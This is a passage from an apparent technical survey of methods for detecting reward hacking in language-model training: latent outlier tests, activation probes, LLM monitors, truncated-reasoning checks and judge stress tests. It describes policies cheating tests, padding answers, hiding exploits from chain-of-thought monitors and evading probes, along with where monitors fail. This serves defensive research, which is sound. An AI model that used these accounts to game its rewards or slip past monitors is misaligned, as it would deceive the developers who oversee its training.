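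*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for exploitation inside a single reward model, whereas an ensemble requires several. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, which its last layer reduces to a score. The space of these vectors is the model's latent space. InfoRM inserts an *information bottleneck* here, a layer that limits how much information from the text can reach the score.

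For each input, the bottleneck gives a mean and a spread for every coordinate of a short code. Training draws the code at random from that distribution, and a small network predicts the reward from the code alone. The aim is to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ the code, $Y$ the preference label, and $I$ mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The code gains from predicting which answer people preferred, and it pays a price, set by $\beta$, for whatever else it retains about the text.

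Mutual information is hard to compute for long texts, so the researchers optimise a bound on it instead. They take the usual preference objective and subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence between each code's distribution and a standard normal distribution. A code that always follows the standard normal distribution carries no information. Each departure from it therefore has to improve the preference predictions enough to outweigh the KL penalty it adds.

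In this compressed space, the starting policy's answers form a fairly compact cloud. The researchers found that many over-optimised answers fell well outside it, and designed the Cluster Separation Index (CSI) to measure this:

1. Collect answers from the starting policy and from the policy in training, and compute their codes with InfoRM.
2. Group the trained policy's codes into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$ with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without being told how many to expect.
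3. Find each cluster's centre and measure its distance $d_i$ to the nearest code from the starting policy.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and add up the results:

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i$$

Suppose 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, giving a CSI of 100 × 0.2 = 20. If ten of them later form a separate cluster at a distance of 5, the CSI rises to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 5 = 68. The CSI grows with the number of answers, so a developer should use the same prompts at every checkpoint. It also has no natural alarm level, so the developer has to set one based on earlier runs or the early part of the current run.

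In a run with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and a standard reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower in a run that used InfoRM as the reward. The first result matters more for detection because InfoRM was monitoring a policy that exploited a different reward model. Miao and colleagues note that the index reacts with some delay and requires extra computation on test prompts.

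### Mahalanobis distance

The 2025 successor replaces the clusters with a distance for each answer. If the starting policy's codes have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then the *Mahalanobis distance* of a new code $s$ is

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix records how much the codes normally vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the codes for ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. A code at a straight-line distance of 10 from the mean then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis and 10 if it lies along the second.

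If the starting policy's codes follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has coordinates. For a code of 128 numbers, one of the two sizes that Miao, Ding and colleagues considered, ordinary answers have an average squared distance of 128, and about 1% of them exceed 168. Their method flags answers beyond this 1% limit, and the share of flagged answers at a checkpoint is the *Mahalanobis outlier probability* (MOP). A healthy run should therefore have a MOP of about 1%.

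The 1% is approximate. Miao and colleagues bring the codes closer to a normal distribution by discarding the starting policy's most extreme answers before the test. This tightens the reference cloud, which could push more of the honest answers over the limit. A developer can check the actual rate by running the test on held-out answers from the starting policy and counting how many it flags.

The researchers tested the method with four language models on 15 datasets. They labelled exploitation by asking GPT-4 whether an answer was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or went off topic. Answers with these faults lay much farther from the starting policy's cloud than the trained policy's other answers did. In training runs with ordinary reward models, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. On one dataset, the researchers also tried two other measures.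 The groups overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance, and cosine distance was near zero for almost every answer.

In tests with Llama2-7B, stopping a standard training run when the MOP indicated exploitation gave better answers, as judged by GPT-4, than adding a KL penalty. This supports using the MOP to monitor a whole run. The evidence is weaker for single answers, because the results are plots of separated groups and don't show how many clean answers would cross a given threshold, which a developer also needs to know.

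The labels are also a weakness, because GPT-4 judged only the content of each answer and did not check whether the fault had raised the reward. An off-topic answer with a low reward would count as exploitation, although it is an ordinary failure. A fluent answer with some needless padding would probably count as normal. The experiments therefore show that the method can detect badly degraded text, which is useful, but they don't test it on subtler exploits.

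The method also needs the bottleneck. In the latent space of a standard reward model, the researchers found that outliers were more scattered and did not reliably mark exploitation. This is probably because such a model keeps much information that has little to do with preference, so an unusual topic or writing style can make an honest answer an outlier. A developer with a standard reward model would have to train an InfoRM alongside it as a monitor.

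The bottleneck does not remove every spurious feature, because the training objective favors keeping anything that helps predict the preference labels, including length. Policies trained on InfoRM wrote shorter answers than policies trained on a standard reward model, so InfoRM seems to remove some of the length bias, but the objective does not guarantee that it will remove the rest.

### The policy's own probabilities

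A detector can also use signals from the policy. The *self-internalization gap*, introduced in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it. During training the policy sees only the user's prompt. At each checkpoint, the researchers add the rubric to the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and compute the average log probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric in the context and once without. The gap is

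$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\ell_{\text{prompt only}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\big]$$

Suppose the tokens of these answers have a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is $\ln(0.40/0.50)$, or −0.22. If the probability without the rubric later rises to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11, which means the policy now writes more as though it had read the rubric. With the sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between writing with the rubric and writing without it.

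This gap should shrink as a policy learns to satisfy the rubric. There is no particular reason to expect it to shrink when the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, since those mistakes are not written in the rubric. Once exploitation dominates, the gap should stop shrinking or widen again.

The researchers tested this in four runs with Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with a weak or a strong judge. With the weak judge, the gap was narrowest in the middle of training and then levelled off or widened. With the strong judge, it kept narrowing until the end. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the three reference judges gave their highest reward. The training reward was not a similar warning sign, since under the weak judge it peaked at the final checkpoint, after the reference reward had begun to fall. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion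 parameters showed the same pattern.

Within each run, the correlation between the gap and the reference reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. These figures may overstate the relationship, because any two quantities that rise together early in training will correlate. The matching turning points are better evidence, but each setting had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the timing would vary between runs.

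Exploitation was under way long before the gap turned. At the first checkpoint of the weak medical run, the reference judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, and by the end this share had risen to 65%. The turn marks roughly when further training stopped helping. A developer can recognise it only after several more checkpoints, so they need to keep the earlier ones.

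The gap's main weakness is that it cannot reveal flaws in the rubric it is measured against. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap closed throughout, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The policy had learned to satisfy a rubric that rewarded partly the wrong things. The gap also has no direct equivalent for an ordinary reward model, which has no written criteria to put in the policy's context.

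### Classifiers on the policy's activations

A language model computes a vector of *activations* at each layer for each token. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from these vectors, such as whether the model is exploiting its scorer. The evidence in this section comes from coding agents, whose scorers are usually test programs rather than learned reward models, but it is relevant to building probes for any task.

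In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. The model had up to three turns per attempt and received the test results after each one. In some attempts it could edit the visible tests, and in others only its own solution. An automated judge labelled shortcuts such as weakening a test or writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked.

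The study labels attempted shortcuts and successful exploits separately. An *attempted shortcut* is an episode whose final files show cheating, whether or not it worked. A *successful exploit* must also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. If an agent deletes one failing test but another visible test still fails, the episode is an attempted shortcut but not a successful exploit.

The choice of label had a large effect when the agent could edit the tests. The table gives the AUROC calculated within each problem, then averaged across problems. The self-report probe runs the model again on the question "Did you respond truthfully?" with the fixed answer "Yes", and classifies the activations at the end. MultiMax scores every token as the agent writes, using activations from two layers, and averages the eight highest scores.

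| Detector | Trained and tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained and tested on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report probe | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |
| MultiMax | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.246 | 0.833 |

An AUROC of 0.149 means the probe usually scored honest work higher than cheating. Of 11,003 attempted shortcuts in this part of the training data, only 294 succeeded. Labelling only the successes as cheating therefore marked about 97% of the attempts as clean, so the classifiers learned to give them low scores. When the agent could not edit the tests, most shortcuts succeeded and the choice of label mattered much less.

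The same mistake is possible with a learned reward model. If a policy flatters users in a thousand answers and the reward model scores fifty of them too highly, a classifier trained with only those fifty as positives will learn to treat the other 950 as clean. Labelling every attempt would also give an earlier warning, before the policy has learned which attempts raise its reward. But flattery and padding are harder to label than a deleted test, because an honest writer may also compliment a good question or explain something at length.

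Over all the test problems, MultiMax reached an AUROC of 0.987 and took about 3 milliseconds, compared with roughly 30 for the self-report probes. The 22 file features reached 0.985 without using any activations, and chance could explain the difference between this score and MultiMax's. A detector that combined activations with file features reached 0.997. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 99% of attempts, compared with 91% to 93% for the self-report probes. These results don't show whether activations would matter more for prose, where there are no test files to inspect, or would carry less information about exploitation.

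Activations can also give a warning before the agent finishes. MultiMax had an AUROC of 0.917 when half of the last turn was written and 0.949 when three quarters was written. These cutoffs are based on the length of the turn, so the results do not show that the detector reacted before the shortcut itself.

The original instructions told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so it was unclear whether the classifiers would work on unprompted cheating. Jiang and colleagues removed this wording and kept the thresholds that had given 1% false positives. When the agent could not edit the tests, it cheated in only 37 of 4,000 attempts. MultiMax caught 73% of these (about 27) and flagged about 0.1% of the honest attempts (about four). When the agent could edit the tests, it still cheated in 19.5% of attempts. MultiMax caught 82% of these and flagged 3.0% of the honest attempts, three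 times the intended rate.

HackTrace's classifiers were tested on new problems, but their training data included labelled examples of every kind of shortcut in the test, including test tampering and hard-coded outputs. HackTrace is therefore less general than a latent outlier test, which needs no examples of exploitation. Its high scores show that a probe can recognise known kinds of cheating in new settings, but they don't measure how well it would detect a kind left out of its training data. If a probe's score is also used as a penalty in training, the policy may learn to evade the probe.

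### When exploitation looks ordinary

Like Pan and colleagues' baselines, detectors based on ensemble disagreement or latent outliers rely on exploitation looking unusual. Repetitive or off-topic text does look unusual, but lists, polite openings and long explanations are common in both everyday writing and the preference data. A policy can exploit these features by using them more often, even if no single answer would have looked strange before training.

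Suppose a policy uses bullet points in 30% of its answers before training and 90% afterwards, often where they don't help. The reward models were trained on many lists and may all score the new ones highly. In InfoRM's latent space, each new answer may fall among the lists that the starting policy wrote. A detector that examines answers one at a time would then have little to flag.

A rough calculation shows how much it could miss. Suppose the change moves the average code by half a standard deviation in one direction and leaves the spread the same. With 128 coordinates, the average squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 128 to 128.25, while the alarm limit for an answer is 168. The MOP would hardly move. But if the developer first averages the codes of $n = 500$ answers to get $\bar s$, then the statistic

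$$n\,(\bar s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\bar s-\mu)$$

would average 128 with no change in the policy and 253 with this one. The same 1% limit of 168 applies, so the shift would be obvious.

However, comparing whole sets of answers has the same weakness as the early baselines, because a real improvement can move the average as far as an exploit does. The statistic could have been the same if the extra lists had made the answers clearer, and only an estimate of the true reward would distinguish that improvement from an exploit.

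The self-internalization gap relies less on exploitation producing unusual text. A large part of the exploitation in the weak-judge runs consisted of errors such as meeting only one of two requirements, which look like ordinary incomplete answers. The gap still changed direction because it compares the policy with its own attempt to follow the rubric, not with typical answers. A probe can also detect exploitation that looks ordinary, given enough labelled examples. To use one against needless lists, a developer would need labelled examples of lists that help and lists that only raise the score.

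## General detectors that read responses and reasoning

A language model used as a monitor needs only text, whereas detectors based on activations or latent codes need access to a model's internals. A developer can therefore run the monitor on any policy, through a commercial service if necessary, but it can detect only exploits that the text reveals.

### Setting up a monitor

The developer first chooses what the monitor reads. It gets at least the task and the final response. It may also get the policy's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. For an agent, it may also get the full log of actions and results.

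A monitor that reads only an agent's response can be misled. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows this with two scripted episodes in which an agent had to reconcile six delivery orders and was scored on the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. In the first, the agent reconciled three orders, deleted the other three from the list and submitted a report that was literally true. In the second, it attempted all six, got three wrong by honest mistake and overstated its accuracy. Both episodes earned full marks, although the agent correctly reconciled only three orders in each. A monitor that read only the reports would have had more reason to flag the honest failure.

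The developer then needs a question and a way to turn the reply into a score. Quan and colleagues' prompt describes reward hacking as optimising for a metric in ways that don't serve the intended task. The model must give some reasoning, then the probability "that the user would want you to flag this as a potential reward hack". That number is divided by 100 to give a score, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as an alarm. The prompt also lists examples, including sycophancy and tampering with tests, so even this general detector gets some hints about what to look for.

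Another option is to ask for a one-word verdict and read the score from the monitor's own token probabilities:

$$s = \frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{YES}) + p(\text{NO})}$$

If the monitor gives YES a probability of 0.30 and NO a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.75.

A small monitor can be very sensitive to the wording of its prompt. Kezendirane ran Llama 3.1 8B on 60 agent episodes, including 14 exploit attempts and 35 honest failures. When the prompt defined manipulation as two named actions, the model caught 13 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures. When the prompt defined it by its effect on the score, the model caught four attempts and flagged no honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the second prompt and the same inputs, caught nine attempts and flagged one honest failure, but missed every instance of an exploit that the prompts did not name. These figures are rough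 because there were only 14 attempts.

Giving the monitors more evidence did not reliably help. When Kezendirane added a summary of relevant changes to the full log, the Llama monitor's false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20 under the first prompt. Gemini's catches fell from 11 to 9 and its false alarms from 3 to 1 under the second prompt.

Comparing transcripts may help more. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE (Testing Reward Anomalies in Code Environments), a benchmark of 517 synthetic coding transcripts. GPT-5.2's F1 score, averaged over the hacked and clean classes, was 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. Results were better when groups contained more clean transcripts. Preference training often samples several answers to each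 prompt, so groups are already available, but late in a run every answer in a group may contain the exploit. Adding answers from the starting policy would give the monitor something to compare them with.

### RH-Detect

Quan and colleagues combined eleven public datasets, totalling 92,761 entries, into the RH-Detect benchmark. Their main test used 5,021 units, each a task and one response, from six of the datasets. School of Reward Hacks and a set of coding and literary questions published under the name Jozdien supplied 73% of the units. The rest came from coding and agent datasets, including the TRACE benchmark and MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the evaluation organisation METR. They used six off-the-shelf models as monitors, without extra training.

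| Monitor | Accuracy | Pooled AUROC | Mean AUROC within datasets | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 91.7% | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

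Running one monitor over the whole test cost less than $5, but human review of the alarms could cost far more. If 1% of 10,000 responses contained exploits, then at the rates above, Gemini would wrongly flag about 218 clean responses and GPT-5 Nano about 3,495, so most alarms from either monitor would be false. GPT-5 Nano tends to give clean responses high scores. Raising its threshold would reduce the false alarms but cause it to miss more exploits.

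Accuracy also varied with the kind of exploit and the source of the data. Style gaming covers padding and similar presentation tricks, evaluation gaming covers tricks such as hard-coded answers, and reward tampering means changing the code that computes the score.

| Monitor | Style gaming | Evaluation gaming | Reward tampering | Deception | MALT and TRACE | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
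| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.3% | 90.5% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 94.7% | 91.7% | 99.7% | 92.1% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.3% | 86.8% | 99.4% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.8% | 78.8% | 98.2% | 89.8% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66.2% | 85.6% | 57.8% | 90.4% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four stronger monitors did better on style gaming than on hard-coded answers, probably because the test made style gaming easy to see. Prompts in School of Reward Hacks state how the answer will be scored, so the monitor reads both the scoring rule and the response. In one example, the task is to write a recommendation letter that will be scored partly on its use of positive words, and the hacking response fills the letter with superlatives.

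On MALT and TRACE, where agents use tools over many turns, the same four monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets. Most of the drop came from missing more exploits, with recall falling by 25 to 28 points. GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, was 9.4 points more accurate on the tool-use data. MALT and TRACE also differ from the other datasets in length, task and labelling, so the comparison doesn't show that tool use itself makes exploits harder to detect.

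### How a pooled score can mislead

A monitor can get a high pooled AUROC by recognising datasets instead of exploits. Suppose dataset A has 90 exploits and 10 clean cases, and dataset B has 10 exploits and 90 clean cases. If a monitor scores every case in A at 0.8 and every case in B at 0.2, its AUROC within each dataset is 0.5. When the datasets are pooled, a random exploit outscores a random clean case 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time. Ties count half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

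The six datasets in RH-Detect are each roughly half exploits, which limits this effect. The mix of datasets matters more. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.978 on the four datasets without multi-turn tool use and 0.878 on the two with it, MALT and TRACE. Its pooled AUROC of 0.962 is close to the higher figure because those four datasets supply over 80% of the units. The lower figure is a better guide for a developer who plans to monitor agents. Pooling can also make a monitor look worse, as it did for GPT-5 Nano, probably because that model's scores run higher on some datasets than on others.

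### Removing the reasoning and training the monitor

Showing a monitor the policy's reasoning may improve or worsen detection. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from transcripts, the AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, rose from 0.779 to 0.849. On a separate set of 800 units, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 and left GPT-5 Nano's at 0.816. All three models did much worse when given only the reasoning, with AUROCs between 0.588 and 0.655.

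The small model may have improved because misleading reasoning had kept it from raising an alarm. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), policies trained on misaligned preferences wrote plausible justifications for breaking rules in their prompts. Smaller monitors accepted responses that they would have flagged without these justifications. A developer should therefore test a monitor with and without the reasoning before choosing its input.

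Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B as a YES-or-NO detector. They trained it on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been held out once. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, with gains on five of the six held-out datasets. The largest gain was on the Jozdien set, from 0.745 to 0.984. On School of Reward Hacks, AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

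That failure matters for preference training because School of Reward Hacks contains many of the style exploits. Learning from the other datasets, which consist largely of code, made the detector worse at recognising them. Leaving out the largest dataset also left the least training data, which may explain part of the drop. A reinforcement learning version avoided the drop, but its gain of 0.018 was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning also made the detector more confident in some of its errors, so a developer can't safely read the tuned scores as probabilities.

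### Measuring how early the reward is secured

A policy can hide a shortcut behind reasoning that looks sound. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that an exploit usually takes less work than the task, so they test how much of the written reasoning the policy needed before it could obtain the reward. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), is unrelated to the TRACE benchmark.

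1. Take a response and cut its reasoning off at several points, such as 10%, 20% and so on.
2. At each point, force the policy to answer at once. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers.
3. Score the forced answers with the proxy reward and average the scores.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve:

$$A = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(f)\big]\,df$$

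Here $f$ is the share of reasoning kept and $\hat R(f)$ is the proxy reward of an answer forced at that point. Suppose an honest response earns average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under straight lines joining these points is 0.35. A response that exploits a leaked answer might earn 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.93. The method flags responses whose area exceeds the starting policy's average, and assumes that the starting policy did not exploit anything.

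The mathematics and coding tasks contained planted flaws. In one mathematics setting, the prompt included the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. In another, the answer checker also accepted any negative number, and some policies learned to solve the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Their reasoning looked almost the same as honest reasoning, but when they were forced to answer early, their answers were already negative.

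With leaked answers, the method reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, while a language model monitor that read the full reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In coding, the method scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. When only part of the training data contained a flaw, the method still exceeded 0.8 in mathematics. Across their main tests, Wang, Joshi and colleagues report F1 gains of over 65% against a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics and over 30% against a 32-billion-parameter monitor in coding. Neither the length of the reasoning nor divergence from the starting policy separated exploiting policies from honest ones.

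The method has limitations. A policy that already knows the answer to an easy problem but reasons at length anyway will look like it is cheating. If the starting policy already exploits a flaw, the threshold will be too high. One small policy stopped writing reasoning, which left nothing to cut. Using the area as a training penalty would also favor policies that secure their reward later in their reasoning.

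*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retested the method and proposed one that takes less compute and needs no answer checker. It also forces an early answer, but measures how certain the policy is of that answer, using the negative entropy of its probabilities for the answer's first token, $\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, this is −0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is −0.06. A policy that is nearly certain from the start probably did not need its reasoning to reach the answer.

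In one test with Qwen2.5-3B, a flawed checker accepted any number divisible by five. GPT-4o, reading the reasoning, had an F1 score of 0.60, while the effort-based method and the new method both scored 0.91. The effort-based method took 3.8 seconds per problem, and the new method took 0.35. The comparison somewhat favours these two methods, because the researchers tuned the thresholds for both on labelled examples, while GPT-4o just gave a verdict.

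### From checkable answers to preferences

Wang, Joshi and colleagues call some of their planted flaws reward-model loopholes, but these are rules in an answer checker, not biases that a network learned from human preferences. The difference matters for effort-based detection because an answer to a mathematics problem either earns the reward or doesn't, and an honest policy usually has to reason to earn it. A letter of condolence gets a graded score, and a good writer may earn most of it with hardly any reasoning, so a good letter and a padded one might produce the same curve of score against reasoning length. The entropy method seems even harder to transfer, since a policy can be almost certain that a letter begins with "Dear" without having settled anything else.

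A developer could compare each curve with the starting policy's curve on the same prompt to see whether reward now arrives sooner. Earlier reward might come from a learned habit such as opening with praise, but it could equally come from better writing.

Monitors that read a policy's reasoning can miss exploits because the policy may never mention what the scorer rewards. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. One reward was for exceeding a word limit, another was for preferring Gemini's responses to Claude's when acting as a judge, although people had rated them equally, and the third was for code that passed some tests but not all. The exploiting policies produced the rewarded behaviour in 59% to 100% of cases. The monitor, which saw the task and the reasoning but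 not the answer, flagged only 18% of the exploits on average.

The policies kept reasoning about their instructions while giving answers that broke them. In the judging task, the monitor scored at most 0.04 out of 1 on a combined measure of catching exploits and avoiding false alarms. Yan and Hewitt improved monitoring by having a language model guess from scored responses what the reward favoured, then adding this description to the policy's prompt during training. Their two measures of monitoring rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. Their rewards were simple formulas, but a learned reward model that favours length or one writer's style could plausibly also lead policies to exploit it without mentioning this in their reasoning.

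Flattery may be somewhat easier to detect. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), hints that appealed to sycophancy influenced models in 45.5% of cases. The models acknowledged such hints 43.6% of the time, so a monitor that relied on acknowledgement would still miss more than half of them.

A monitor that reads the response doesn't depend on the reasoning, but preference exploits can be hard to see in the response too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that language models were highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming problems. An answer with two unnecessary headings and a repeated sentence is a more ambiguous case, because the monitor would have to notice a small loss of quality and then guess that the scorer had rewarded it.

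The accuracy of about 95% that Quan and colleagues report on style gaming probably overstates how well monitors would do here, because many of the examples exaggerate the exploit and state the scoring rule. Sycophancy appears only in the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, which the six monitors did not answer. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B had an AUROC of 0.587 on a test set drawn from those questions, which also cover other kinds of exploit. Labeling is another obstacle, since even on the TRACE benchmark's coding transcripts, three software engineers did not fully agree on which ones contained reward hacking (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78). Deshpande and colleagues report that the engineers rejected more samples in subjective categories, so agreement on whether a heading is padding would probably be lower.

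Such subtle exploits may show only as a change over the course of training. For rubric-based training, Wang and colleagues therefore built a language model agent that reads the logs of a run and compares early and late checkpoints.

### Biases the monitor shares with the judge

If an LLM judge gives a padded answer a high score because it mistakes padding for thoroughness, a similar model used as a monitor may make the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges and found that each tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. A monitor from another developer may therefore help, but, as with ensembles of reward models, only against biases the two models don't share.

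The risk is probably greatest for small exploits. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested six language models as judges for twelve biases and found them more vulnerable when the answers were similar in quality. A monitor has to make the same kind of close judgement when a policy's answers have become only slightly worse.

A developer can look for shared biases before training by giving the same counterfactual pairs to the judge and the monitor. Suppose adding a redundant summary raises the judge's average score from 7.0 to 7.6 while the monitor's average suspicion score stays at 0.04. The policy could then earn more reward by adding summaries without triggering the monitor, and the developer would need a specific monitor for redundant summaries.

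## Specific and general detectors tested on the same cases

Comparing detection figures from different studies can't show which kind of detector works better, because the studies use different answers, labels and exploits. For example, a developer can't infer from the AUROCs that Quan and colleagues report for their monitors how a length monitor would have ranked the same responses.

A fair comparison runs specific and general detectors on the same cases. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) did this with answers scored by LLM judges, and Kezendirane did it with agents that reconcile delivery orders. Yan and Hewitt ran only a general detector, but one of their exploits is so simple that the matching specific monitor is obvious.

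### The Evaluator Stress Test

The Evaluator Stress Test (EST) extends the format perturbation test by also changing an answer's content while keeping its layout. If the score depends mainly on content, this second change should lower it more. The EST compares the two effects:

1. Record the judge's score $J(y)$ for an answer $y$.
2. Make five format variants, for instance by removing headers or turning paragraphs into bullet points. These keep the meaning, and their length stays within 5% of the original.
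3. Make five content variants by paraphrasing the answer or extracting its key information. These keep the layout.
4. Check that each variant still means the same as the original.
5. Score the variants and calculate the average drop for each kind of change:

$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = J(y) - \mathbb{E}\big[J(T_{\text{fmt}}(y))\big], \qquad \Delta_{\text{cnt}} = J(y) - \mathbb{E}\big[J(T_{\text{cnt}}(y))\big]$$

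Here $T_{\text{fmt}}$ and $T_{\text{cnt}}$ stand for the format and content changes. The test statistic is the share of the total drop that comes from format,

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Akter and colleagues state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1. They flag an answer when $G$ exceeds a threshold, which they chose on separate labelled data and set at 0.6.

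The checks in step 4, called semantic audits, guard against unrequested changes that rewriters tend to make, such as dropping a fact while removing bullet points. One audit converts both texts to vectors and requires a cosine similarity above 0.85. Another uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another and requires a probability above 0.7 in both directions. Summaries must also keep at least 80% of the key names and entities.

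About 94% of format variants and 92% of content variants passed the audits. When format variants failed, the false positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. Stricter audits cut the false positive rate to 3.1% but lowered recall from 78.6% to 71.3%. Looser audits raised recall to 82.1% and the false positive rate to 14.8%.

The audits suit the format variants better than the content variants. A paraphrase that passes its audit means roughly the same thing as the original, so a good judge should score the two about equally. $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ then measures the judge's sensitivity to wording more than to content, and it may be close to zero for an honest answer. If reformatting that answer lowers its score by only 0.02 points and paraphrasing doesn't change it, $G$ is close to 1 and the test raises a false alarm. A developer could avoid this by also requiring $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ to exceed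 a minimum.

### Working out G for two answers

Akter and colleagues give the score changes for two answers that the judge rated almost equally. The last column here is calculated with their formula, leaving out $\epsilon$.

| Answer | Judge's score | Human score | $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, with many bullet points and headers | 8.2 | 5.1 | +0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |
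| Clear and concise summary | 8.1 | 7.9 | +0.08 | +0.15 | 0.35 |

For the concise summary, $G = 0.08/(0.08 + 0.15) = 0.35$, which is below the threshold. For the repetitive answer, $G = 0.31/(0.31 - 0.12) = 1.63$. The test classifies both correctly, but 1.63 is outside the stated range.

The formula stays between 0 and 1 only when both changes are positive. Paraphrasing the repetitive answer raised its score, which made $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ negative and shrank the denominator. If $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ were −0.30, $G$ would be 31. If it were −0.35, $G$ would be −7.75 and the answer would pass the test, even though the evidence that its score depends on formatting would be just as strong.

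Replacing negative changes with zero would solve this, giving 1.00 and 0.35 for the two answers. Akter and colleagues may have done so in their code, but their definition doesn't include it.

The format changes also need to go in one direction. In one set of summarisation runs, format changes such as adding bullet points and headers raised scores by 0.23 on average, which makes $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ negative under the definition above. An average over variants that add formatting and variants that remove it could be near zero even for a judge that scores answers with bullet points much higher. To measure how much an answer's formatting contributed to its score, a developer should only remove formatting.

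Akter and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gap between the judge's score and the true reward. At a threshold of 0.6, the bound is at most $1.5\,\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ minus an allowance of up to 0.15 for audit errors. For the repetitive answer, with the full allowance, the bound is −0.33. Because it is negative, it does not show that the judge overrates the answer. The bound is useful only when changing the content lowers the score substantially, which does not happen in this example of format exploitation.

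### Six detectors on 1,200 labelled cases

For the main comparison, Akter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 models on summarisation, instruction following, refusals and long-form questions with citations. GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B was the judge. Human raters labelled 1,200 response pairs, and 17.1% of the cases involved exploitation.

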